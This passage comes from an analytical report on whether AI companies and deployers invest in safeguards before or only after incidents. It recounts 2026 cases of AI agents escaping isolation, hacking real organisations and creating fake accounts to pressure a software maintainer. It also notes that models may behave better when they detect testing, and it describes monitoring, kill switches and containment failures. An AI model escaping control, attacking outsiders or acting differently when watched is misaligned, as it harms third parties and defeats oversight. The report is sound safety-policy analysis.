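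The first measure is the clearest case of reactive investment, because OpenAI imposed it immediately after the incident. OpenAI adopted the measures for Astra after a test. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework seems to have worked as intended, but the break-in had become public only 17 days earlier, and OpenAI might have read the same test results less cautiously if it had not happened.

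The measures were expensive, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen cheaper ones. OpenAI says the security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The size of OpenAI's response is somewhat surprising. Evidence from ordinary data breaches suggests that companies spend according to their own losses, but Hugging Face was the direct victim, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own products or customers' data. OpenAI may have expected future losses, such as from lawsuits or strict new laws, or worried that agents able to break into another company could also damage its own systems. The incident was also unusually public, and publicity seems to make breached companies respond more.

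### A second escape in September

On September 20, soon after the new controls took effect, an agent in a training run that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The pause lasted until October 1.

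Even in this case, it is not entirely clear what triggered the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that OpenAI's incident report links it to the September 20 escape, but the headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* suggests a different trigger. OpenAI may have been reacting to several worrying events at once.

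The escape gives some evidence about which of the August measures worked. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken about nine days to notice that something was wrong. Detection seems to have improved greatly, although the two events were very different. OpenAI had said in August that it was strengthening isolation from the internet, but this isolation failed at least once. OpenAI was still moving its research to more secure environments, so the affected run may not have had all the new protections. According to TechSpot, a "kill switch" also failed.

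OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more training against such behavior instead of restarting the affected one, 北京商报 reports. Discarding part of a training run is a sacrifice, so this response is easier to classify as substantive than a new policy document would be.

OpenAI had already made what it called a safety case for the run, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run was safe enough to go ahead. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. A week after the escape, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyze than aviation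 or nuclear power. Such documents will prevent few incidents unless someone tries to prove their assumptions wrong.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the measures then in place:

- Frontier training runs have no live access to the internet, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
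- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.
- OpenAI monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and most other uses.

The last measure reflects OpenAI's conclusion that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Most of the measures match specific failures from the summer, which suggests a substantive response, but the list consists of OpenAI's own claims. A stop order that takes 35 seconds in a drill may take longer when an agent has already interfered with the equipment, and two months without a reported escape is too short to show that the problem is solved.

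### Anthropic's incidents and a British test

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left the models connected. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报.

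Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal tests too. According to Raftari, it then described software that blocks suspicious actions and alerts staff, stronger isolation, checks of the test environment before each test, and continuous monitoring. 北京商报 adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. If that figure is right, it is one of the few direct measurements of an AI company's spending on safeguards after an incident. Moving that many engineers off product work is expensive, though the figure does not show how long they stayed or what they achieved.

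Anthropic made these pauses months after dropping its promise to stop training when safeguards were inadequate. The promised pause was of a different kind, but the contrast suggests that a written commitment is an imperfect guide to what a company will do after an incident.

In a separate case in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world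 harm resulted, which makes the event close to a near miss.

The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, its usual practice at the time, and Anthropic's normal protections against hacking were switched off for the test. The institute has since ended that practice and improved its isolation and monitoring. Anthropic's account of its own security improvements came out on August 31, four weeks after the institute's first report, so Anthropic may have made them in response to both this case and its own incidents.

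It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has fixed the model's behavior. Newer Claude models behaved better in repeats of the test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. The improvement could come from better training, or from the newer models detecting more often that they are being tested. In the second case, they might behave worse when they don't detect a test.

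*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Asking a model what it would do is therefore not enough to establish how it will behave. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, which gives those companies a reason to check their own without waiting for an incident.

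### Checks by outsiders

Outside scrutiny helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 test records but left out a set from tests in which models had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting records to share with METR, and the omitted set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

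For about seven months, Anthropic did not know the January incident had happened, so it could not have learned from it. A developer that monitors its models badly will know of fewer incidents and have less direct experience, so a clean record is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November a voluntary pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. On-site assessors can check whether a safeguard runs as announced, which readers of a company's website cannot. The pilot's value will depend on what the assessors can see and publish. If they find a gap before an agent exploits it, OpenAI can learn from it before anyone is harmed. But OpenAI announced the pilot four months after the break-in, so it is weak evidence that developers will invite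 such checks before an incident of their own.

### Little evidence of learning from competitors

The timing of the July disclosures is the strongest hint that one developer learned from another. Anthropic searched its old test records and reported three incidents within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. In late July, the testing company Irregular also notified Google that its Gemini model had accessed three real organizations during tests in May. OpenAI's disclosure could plausibly have led other companies to look for similar cases, but Raftari gives only the order of events and no evidence of what prompted the searches.

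If OpenAI's disclosure did prompt other developers to act, it mainly led them to check whether they had the same problem. Anthropic made its larger changes only after finding incidents of its own. Google judged that the three organizations had suffered no damage, and the public learned of the case only in September, through the press. Google had not published a technical report by the time of Raftari's study that month, so outsiders could not tell how much the company had changed.

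Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material may be another case, since the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But Moonshot said it aimed to limit misuse by people, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's models to break in. Moonshot may also have chosen its training data before July.

Developers may learn some lessons from each other in private. OpenAI says it works with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to develop a shared understanding of how attackers could misuse models. A developer that hears there about a competitor's near miss could change its own tests without the public learning about the near miss or the change.

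## Companies that deploy AI and what surveys say about their spending

Companies that deploy AI decide how much to spend on checking a model's answers, limiting its permissions and monitoring its use. None of the main surveys compares this spending between companies that have had an incident and similar companies that have not. Some do show how common safeguards are among companies that report no incident.

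### Safeguards without an incident

McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance, ran the most useful survey together with the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly report on AI. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organizations responded in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents all worked on AI governance, risk or investment, so the sample probably underrepresents companies where nobody has such a job.

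Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that only 8% of the organizations surveyed reported an AI incident, the same share as a year earlier, and 5% didn't know. The share with no policies on "responsible AI", a broad term for keeping AI safe, fair and lawful, fell from 24% to 11%. So at least roughly three quarters of the sample had a policy and no known incident. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that organizations do nothing until they have an incident, though some may have had one in earlier years, and some may not follow their policies.

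Budgets are better evidence. Most organizations with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million on responsible AI, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1%, so these budgets are real but small relative to revenue. Stanford HAI breaks them down by revenue, not by incident history. Even the full data would reveal little about the effect of incidents, because only about 40 organizations (8% of 500) reported having any.

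Incidents do not seem to have been the main reason for the recent growth in safeguards. The share of organizations working to reduce inaccurate outputs rose from 55% to 71% in one year, while the share with an incident did not change. Regulation probably mattered more, since only 12% said that no law or standard had influenced their practices. But organizations may have answered from impressions rather than counts, since a quarter said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, about three times as many as reported having an incident in either year.

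Official statistics suggest that ordinary businesses do much less. DSIT and the Home Office, two UK government departments with no commercial interest in the results, surveyed a representative sample of 2,112 businesses for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of these had any cybersecurity practices for it. That group includes companies that had not started using AI, and very small businesses dominate the average, so large deployers are probably better protected.

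The same survey provides some evidence on whether businesses learn from attacks on others. In interviews, businesses said that highly publicized attacks had made them take the risk more seriously, but the share that trained their staff in security stayed at 19%. Some other safeguards became more common, such as requiring a second identity check at login, which rose from 40% to 47% of businesses.

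### Spending plans after a breach and after a warning

IBM, which sells security products, sponsors a yearly study of companies that have had data breaches. In the latest one, 64% of the 602 organizations planned to increase security spending after their breach (IBM, 2026). In a follow-up in May 2026, 85% planned an increase after learning how well the newest AI models can hack. IBM presents this as a sign that organizations are starting to act on future risks instead of waiting for an incident.

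Only 78% of the 456 organizations in the follow-up had heard about these models, so the 85% is presumably a share of that group. If so, it equals about 66% of all organizations in the follow-up, almost the same as the 64% who planned to spend more after a breach.

Every organization in both groups had also been breached already, so the study can't show how a warning affects a company with no incident of its own. The organizations also reported only plans, which don't commit them to spending and vary a lot from year to year. A year earlier, only 49% of breached organizations planned to invest in security, according to IBM (2025).

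### Why incident rates range from 8% to 95%

The highest estimates of how many companies have had an AI incident come from companies that sell help with the problem. The risk advisory company Kroll commissioned a survey of 1,000 people who make security decisions. Infosys, which sells AI and consulting services, surveyed more than 1,500 executives, according to Digital Commerce 360. Smart Industry's *AI ‘governance gap’ persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* (2026) reports that Kiteworks, which sells data security software, surveyed more than 450 professionals in security, compliance, risk and IT.

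| Survey | What counts as an incident | Period | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey and the AI Index | Harm to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment | 2025 | 8% |
| IBM (breached organizations only) | A breach targeting an AI model or application | One year | Over 20% |
| Kiteworks, via Smart Industry (AI deployers only) | An AI-related incident | One year | Almost two-thirds |
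| Kroll | A security incident involving AI applications or models | Two years | 76% |
| Infosys, via Digital Commerce 360 | Includes privacy breaches, biased outputs and regulatory violations | Two years | 95% |

The Infosys figure is so high partly because its definition is broad. A company that uses AI heavily for two years will almost certainly see a biased output, even if it harms nobody. But on average, about four in ten of the executives described the damage as severe or extremely severe, so trivial errors cannot explain the whole difference from McKinsey's 8%.

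Kroll's figure is more than nine times McKinsey's, even though Kroll counted only security incidents, a narrower category than harm in general. Kroll's longer period explains little of the difference. If 8% of companies had an incident each year at random, about 15% would have one within two years.

The choice of respondents probably matters more. A security manager sees attacks that a governance executive never hears about, and may count near misses, or attempts that did no harm, as incidents. A company that sells protection also has a commercial reason to define an incident broadly.

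MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?* warns that companies that invest very little may find no problems because they aren't looking for them. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite a finding that fewer than half of organizations monitor their deployed AI systems, and only 9% of small firms do.

Comparing companies' reported incidents with their spending can be misleading. Monitoring is a safeguard that also detects incidents, so a company that starts monitoring its AI will report higher spending and more incidents at the same time, even if no incident prompted the spending.

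Some companies may not know how they would respond to an incident. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells training and certificates, polled more than 3,400 people in fields such as auditing, security and privacy. It found that 56% did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be ultimately responsible for the system. However, the poll measures what individuals know, and an auditor may be unaware of an off switch that the engineers test regularly.

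### Kroll's least and most mature companies

Kroll also grouped companies by "cyber maturity", roughly how well developed their security is. Of the least mature companies, 89% had a security incident involving AI in the past two years, compared with 54% of the most mature. Kroll, which sells cybersecurity services, concludes that strong foundations "directly translate" into resilience.

The survey, conducted in November and December 2025, covered companies with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Only 10% of them reached the highest level, according to TechSpective's *The gap between buying security and actually having it* (2026), so the 54% describes about 100 companies, with a margin of error from about 44% to 64%. The gap is probably too wide to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear.

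Safeguards may have prevented incidents at the mature companies. About 69% of them ran AI on a central platform with security controls, compared with 39% of the least mature. They were also six times as likely to spend more than a fifth of their AI budget on security testing. A preventive effect would be consistent with the hospital study, which linked early investment to fewer breaches. But mature companies may differ in other ways, such as avoiding the riskiest uses of AI.

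ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach in IBM's study lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weaker evidence for the controls than it seems, because only 40% of all the organizations in the study used any on their AI models. Most of those that avoided an AI-related breach may have lacked them too.

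Mature companies may also count incidents differently. An experienced security team might treat a blocked attack as routine, while a company without such a team might call it an incident. Poor detection cannot explain the gap, because it would hide incidents mainly at the least mature companies. Only 11% of those companies reported no incidents, so finding the hidden incidents would widen the gap slightly.

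Incidents may also have led to little investment. Almost nine in ten of the least mature companies had recently had an incident, and their security was still poor. If incidents reliably made companies invest heavily, many victims would have moved into the mature group, raising that group's incident rate and narrowing the gap between the two. But security takes years to build, and some of the incidents may have happened only weeks before the survey. Some companies in the mature group may have become mature because of an incident.

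In the same Kroll survey, 80% of companies had increased their security budgets for 2026 and 76% had had an AI-related incident, so at least 4% of all companies increased their budgets without having had one. Among the companies with no incident, anywhere from a sixth to all of them could have increased their budgets. Kroll could answer part of this question by publishing the share that increased budgets among companies with an incident and among those without.

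Kroll's *Bridging the Cyber Resiliency Gap* (2026) found that almost all the companies it surveyed had a plan for responding to incidents, and just 3% updated it only after an incident. Updating a plan costs little, though, so this is weak evidence of whether companies wait for an incident before making larger investments.

### What a panel could show

A panel, which questions the same companies every year, could show whether safeguards or incidents came first and so test each explanation.

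| Explanation | What the panel should find |
|---|---|
| Safeguards prevent incidents | Companies that add safeguards one year have fewer incidents the next year than similar companies that do not |
| Mature companies count differently | The gap shrinks when every company classifies the same list of example events |
| Incidents do not lead to investment | After a first incident, spending grows no faster than at similar companies without one |

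More than one of these could be true. The panel would also have to record when each company began monitoring its AI, or better detection would look like a rise in incidents.

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* already does something similar for security in general. According to the *Cyber Security Longitudinal Study Wave 5 Technical report*, 70% of the organizations in the fifth round had also taken part in the fourth.

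An AI version of the UK panel would need a careful definition of an incident. In the panel's fifth round, 82% of businesses reported some kind of cyber incident, which leaves few unaffected companies for comparison. At McKinsey's rate of 8%, an AI panel of 500 companies would have only about 40 affected companies a year, so it would need several thousand members or many years of data.

### Who invests, the provider or the deployer

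A deployer may spend little on safeguards because it expects the provider that built the model to have made it safe. Tsoy (2026) models this relationship in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, with one provider and several competing deployers. The deployers could be travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about cancelling a booking. Wrong answers cost the agencies money through fines or a damaged reputation.

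The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency decides how much safety training to add. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of errors when the model has only its baseline safety. The provider trains the model on n safety examples, and the agency adds k of its own. The provider's examples fit the agency's business less well, so the exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, makes them count for less. The parameter β determines how quickly more training reduces errors. Tsoy notes that the formula has the same form as one that Gordon and Loeb used for security breaches.

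Each agency has a total amount of safety training that maximizes its profit, and it adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. Suppose this total equals 100 of the agency's own examples and ρ is ½, so the provider's examples count as the square root of their number. If the provider uses 2,500 examples, they count as 50, and each agency adds 50. If the provider uses 6,400, they count as 80, each agency adds only 20, and the chatbots are no safer than before. Further investment by the provider makes the chatbots safer only once it has reached 10,000 examples, at which point the agencies add none.

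The provider's training benefits every agency, unlike an agency's own training, which benefits only that agency. A provider with many customers therefore has more reason to invest. It earns the money back by charging more for a safer model, but it keeps only part of the gain because it has to negotiate the fees. If ρ is ½ and the provider keeps half the gain, it invests only a quarter of what would maximize the industry's total profit, as long as the agencies are still adding training of their own.

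The agencies tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's profit, because lower costs help them win customers from each other. They may still invest too little to protect the public, because they consider only their own costs.

The companies in this model know how often errors happen and what they cost, and they invest before an incident occurs. The model shows that self-interest can be enough to make companies invest early when errors are common and expensive for the deployer, but it does not show that real companies know the odds this well.

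Making the provider legally liable does not necessarily increase investment. If a regulator only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and investment stays the same. Adding new liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may mainly reduce profits, which can reduce investment.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that deployers know how much the provider has invested. In practice, they have little information about this. Stanford HAI compared the safety and responsibility tests that makers of leading models report, and most entries in the comparison were empty. Many buyers also do not examine their suppliers' security closely. In the UK government's survey, only 15% of businesses reviewed the security risks from their direct suppliers. When buying software,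 38% did not treat security as a major concern because they bought from established companies.

The provider's work also cannot replace every safeguard, because training a model on more safety examples would not fix a deployer's cloud settings. In IBM's study, the most common causes of AI-related breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%).

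### Two responses to an AI failure

Williams and Scurrell's list of failures includes Tessa, a support chatbot from the US National Eating Disorders Association that gave harmful weight-loss advice. The association took Tessa offline at the end of May 2023, after a user made the advice public. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added generative AI in an upgrade the year before. The association said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass said its contract covered it. The association acted quickly once the failure was public, but it had relied on Cass without knowing what Cass had changed.

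A company can respond to another company's failure, as Toyota did in 2018. On March 18, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and two days later Toyota paused its own tests of automated driving on US public roads. Toyota was developing its own system, so it was not a typical deployer. It said it was concerned about the crash's emotional effect on its test drivers, and did not say that its cars might have the same fault.

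Clear examples are harder to find among companies that only buy AI. A company that restricts its coding agent after reading that another company's agent deleted a database has little reason to announce it.

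## Policies that act before an organization's own incident

An incident shows an organization what can go wrong, creates a sense of urgency and costs it money. Laws and industry schemes can try to have similar effects on organizations that have had no incident. Reporting schemes provide information about what can go wrong. Publicity and testing mainly create urgency. Spending rules, insurance, audits and liability make it more expensive to neglect safeguards.

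### The value of other companies' incident data

A company may reasonably delay buying a safeguard until it knows how serious a threat is. Gordon and colleagues argue that it can learn this sooner from other companies' incident data. In their hypothetical example, a company can hire a security consultant for $1 million, either now or a month into the year. The consultant would prevent losses of either $200,000 or $40,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will find out which after one month.

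The company should wait a month and hire the consultant only if the losses turn out to be high, because this has an expected gain of $600,000. Hiring the consultant now has an expected gain of $440,000, which is twelve months at an average of $120,000, minus the fee.

Now suppose the company joins a group whose members tell each other about their breaches, and can then predict its own losses with 85% accuracy. When it predicts high losses, hiring the consultant immediately is worth $1.112 million on average, compared with $1.02 million for waiting. When it predicts low losses, waiting is still better. The overall expected gain rises to $646,000, and the company now half the time buys protection without waiting.

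If the predictions are less than about 72% accurate, the company should wait, whatever the prediction is. If they are perfect, it hires the consultant as often as a company that waits, but a month earlier. At 85% accuracy, its chance of ever hiring the consultant rises from 50% to 57.5%, because the reports sometimes produce false alarms. Shared data therefore affects the timing of this company's spending more than the amount.

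The example assumes that members report honestly and that the group excludes companies that use others' information without sharing their own. In interviews, executives told Gordon and colleagues that sharing could be very valuable but that they wanted some protection from legal liability for what they shared. Executives in a later survey said that government help with information sharing would do little to make them spend more. They preferred grants, tax breaks and cost sharing, but companies have an obvious financial interest in saying so. A company may also join a group only after its own incident, as Target did when it joined one for the financial industry after its 2013 breach.

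Incident data is least useful for rare disasters, because even the pooled records of ten developers would probably not contain one. Near misses happen more often, so developers can learn more from them.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential reports of dangerous situations. NASA removes details that would identify the people involved, alerts those who can fix urgent problems and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

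A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report with NASA within ten days. NASA has no power to punish anyone. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so it encourages people to report near misses without excusing them when they cause serious harm.

The number of accidents the reporting system has prevented is hard to measure because the system covers the whole country, leaving no similar group of airlines for comparison. Airlines improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious, so collecting reports is probably not enough unless someone also explains why a harmless-looking event was dangerous.

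A similar system for AI could find problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name may not hide its identity. Attackers could also learn from a detailed report how to get around a safeguard, so the system might have to share some reports only with other developers.

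### What the AI reporting laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The table compares the California and New York laws with European rules and a US order on automated vehicle crashes. The details of California's SB 53 come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and those of New York's RAISE Act come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

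| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom and how fast | What other companies can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Critical safety incidents | State emergency office within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No individual reports; the state must produce an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
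| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | A new state office within 72 hours | Reports are exempt from the public records law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses the law calls high-risk | Serious incidents | National authorities within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise | No routine publication of reports |
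| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | No routine publication of reports |
| US crash reporting order, as revised in 2025 | Vehicle makers and operators named in the order | Crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | The road safety regulator within 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles | Most of the data, which the regulator publishes |

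The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so the reporting duty for those systems has little practical effect yet. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The third is harm from a catastrophe, a threshold the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

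California's AI safety law did not cover the first known case in which an AI developer's models broke into another company. The break-in, at Hugging Face, fell outside the law because it injured nobody and because hacking another company does not count as deceiving the developer. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. The public learned of the break-in because the companies disclosed it.

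Legislators and regulators may also need an incident before they act. A month after its disclosure, OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order followed alarm over rogue AI and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

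SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, even if no incident has occurred. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page for the law, links to a portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports, including reports from the public. A regulator could use the summaries to notice that a developer is taking more risk before anything goes wrong.

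Companies may report more candidly when reports are confidential, and attackers learn less. Breach laws that require companies to notify a regulator also seem to reduce identity theft more than the basic duty to notify customers. But other developers learn almost nothing from a confidential report. The law lets California share reports with its legislature, governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention other developers. The yearly summary will probably have to be vague to protect companies' identities, and an incident from January might not appear in it for a year.

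Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help regulators see patterns, but developers would learn from each other's incidents only if a regulator also wrote up the lessons for them, as NASA does for airlines.

The crash order is the only rule in the table that lets competitors read about individual incidents soon after they happen. But companies can keep some details confidential, and crash counts do not show which vehicles are most dangerous without knowing how far they drove. There seems to be no good study of whether the order led companies to add safeguards.

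### Publicizing a neighbor's violations

The best evidence on urgency comes from workplace safety. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a large fine. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, tested whether this publicity made other workplaces safer. (Matthew Johnson is an economist and did not work on the hospital study by Kwon and Johnson.)

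A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicize the larger fine. Johnson therefore compared what happened near workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers had little opportunity to keep their fines below it.

According to an earlier version of the study, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers, a 73% drop. Earlier research had estimated that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Publicity about a nearby workplace therefore seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection did. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also became less common, so safety improved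 as well as compliance.

Johnson's published paper estimates that one press release prevents as many violations as 210 inspections. The 2017 version put the number at 40 or more, probably because it counted a smaller area. Johnson told Safety+Health, in its article *Regulation by Shaming*, that the 210 figure rests on some assumptions and starts from about 311 inspections of similar workplaces within 31 miles (50 kilometers) after a press release. Johnson's slides, *Regulation by Shaming* (2022), estimate that workplaces in this wider area improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. The exact number is uncertain, but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

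The improvement seems to have lasted. *Regulation by Shaming* estimates in its appendix that a fine above the cutoff led to 0.42 fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the first six months and 0.50 fewer in the third year. Both estimates are imprecise, and they are smaller than 1.7 partly because not every fine above the cutoff led to a press release. But they show no sign of the rapid fading seen in companies' cash reserves after a nearby hurricane. This may be because OSHA kept issuing press releases, so employers still had reason to avoid one.

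Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that publicity improved workplaces only where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that publicity gives workers more leverage to demand safer conditions only if they can make refusal expensive for their employer. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

A regulator could use the same approach for AI by announcing, before anyone is harmed, that a developer has broken its own safety rules. But OSHA has detailed standards and inspectors who know how to find violations. Its rules also protect employees of the companies it names, whereas AI incidents often harm outsiders with no leverage over the developer. Publicity may work better when a developer depends on a few large customers, or on researchers who could easily find another job.

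California and New York keep incident reports confidential, which reduces some of this pressure, but enforcement can still be public. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced a dedicated enforcement team on November 17. If the state sues a developer, other developers will probably read the complaint closely.

### Outside tests and rehearsed incidents

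A test can create urgency by showing a company that its own system is dangerous, as OpenAI's tests of Astra may have done in August. Outside testers have less reason to overlook a problem, and their involvement can help even before they test anything. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic found an incident it had missed.

SB 53 does little to require outside testing. Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and with each new frontier model they release, they must report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

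Testing is well suited to rare disasters because testers can create dangerous situations that almost never occur in normal use. But a model may behave better when it detects a test, and a badly isolated test can cause an incident, as several did in 2026.

In an incident exercise, staff rehearse their response to an invented failure. For example, a company might tell its engineers that a coding agent is deleting customers' files and time how long they take to stop it. The company could learn within an hour that nobody on duty has permission to shut the agent down. ISACA's poll on halting AI systems suggests that many companies may have this problem.

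Exercises are cheap, but there is little evidence on whether they lead companies to spend more on safeguards. Their effect could fade as quickly as the effect of seeing a flood on the news, so companies would probably need to repeat them. But the organizer can present the event as a disaster that almost happened, and people in the near-miss experiments were more careful when they saw an event that way.

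### A minimum level of spending

A law could require every company to spend a minimum amount on safeguards. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) tested this idea in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, using a simulation of 5,000 companies and 50 ransomware groups. In each round, each company invests in security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever it expects to cost least. The ransomware groups need money to attack, and do so only when they expect to profit.

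Hastings and Sethumadhavan took many starting values from industry data. The average company spends about 1% of its resources on security each year and stops 28% of attacks. They ran each version of the simulation 100 times.

When spending was voluntary, companies lost all their wealth in every run. Most initially bought neither security nor insurance, and by the time they started investing more, the attackers had grown rich. Companies also lost everything with a 1% spending minimum, although most of the money went to security instead of ransoms. With a 2% minimum, attacks stopped early and companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth.

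The difference arises because attackers start with small, poorly protected companies and use the ransoms to fund attacks on stronger ones. A 1% minimum leaves enough easy targets to fund further attacks, while a 2% minimum makes the attackers run out of money. A company that neglects its security therefore harms the others, even if each one makes the best choice for itself.

The advantage of the 2% rule depends partly on the simulation stopping after 50 rounds without an attack. A company that spends 2% of its remaining wealth each round has about 36% of its original wealth after 50 rounds. After 250 rounds it would have less than 1%, even without an attack, because companies in the main version earn no income. In another version, companies' wealth grows at a fixed rate each round. If that rate is 1% or more, they outgrow their losses even though their security falls to zero. Hastings and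 Sethumadhavan decline to draw strong conclusions from that version and do not claim the model is fully realistic.

The simulation is therefore better evidence that weak companies can endanger strong ones than that 2% is the right spending minimum. The simulation may apply to deployers that face organized criminals, but when a model malfunctions, there is no attacker whose budget companies could exhaust. For frontier developers, the case for a minimum would have to rest on harm to outsiders. Companies could also easily satisfy a spending rule with poor safeguards, or by relabeling the salaries of existing staff.

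### When insurance replaces safeguards

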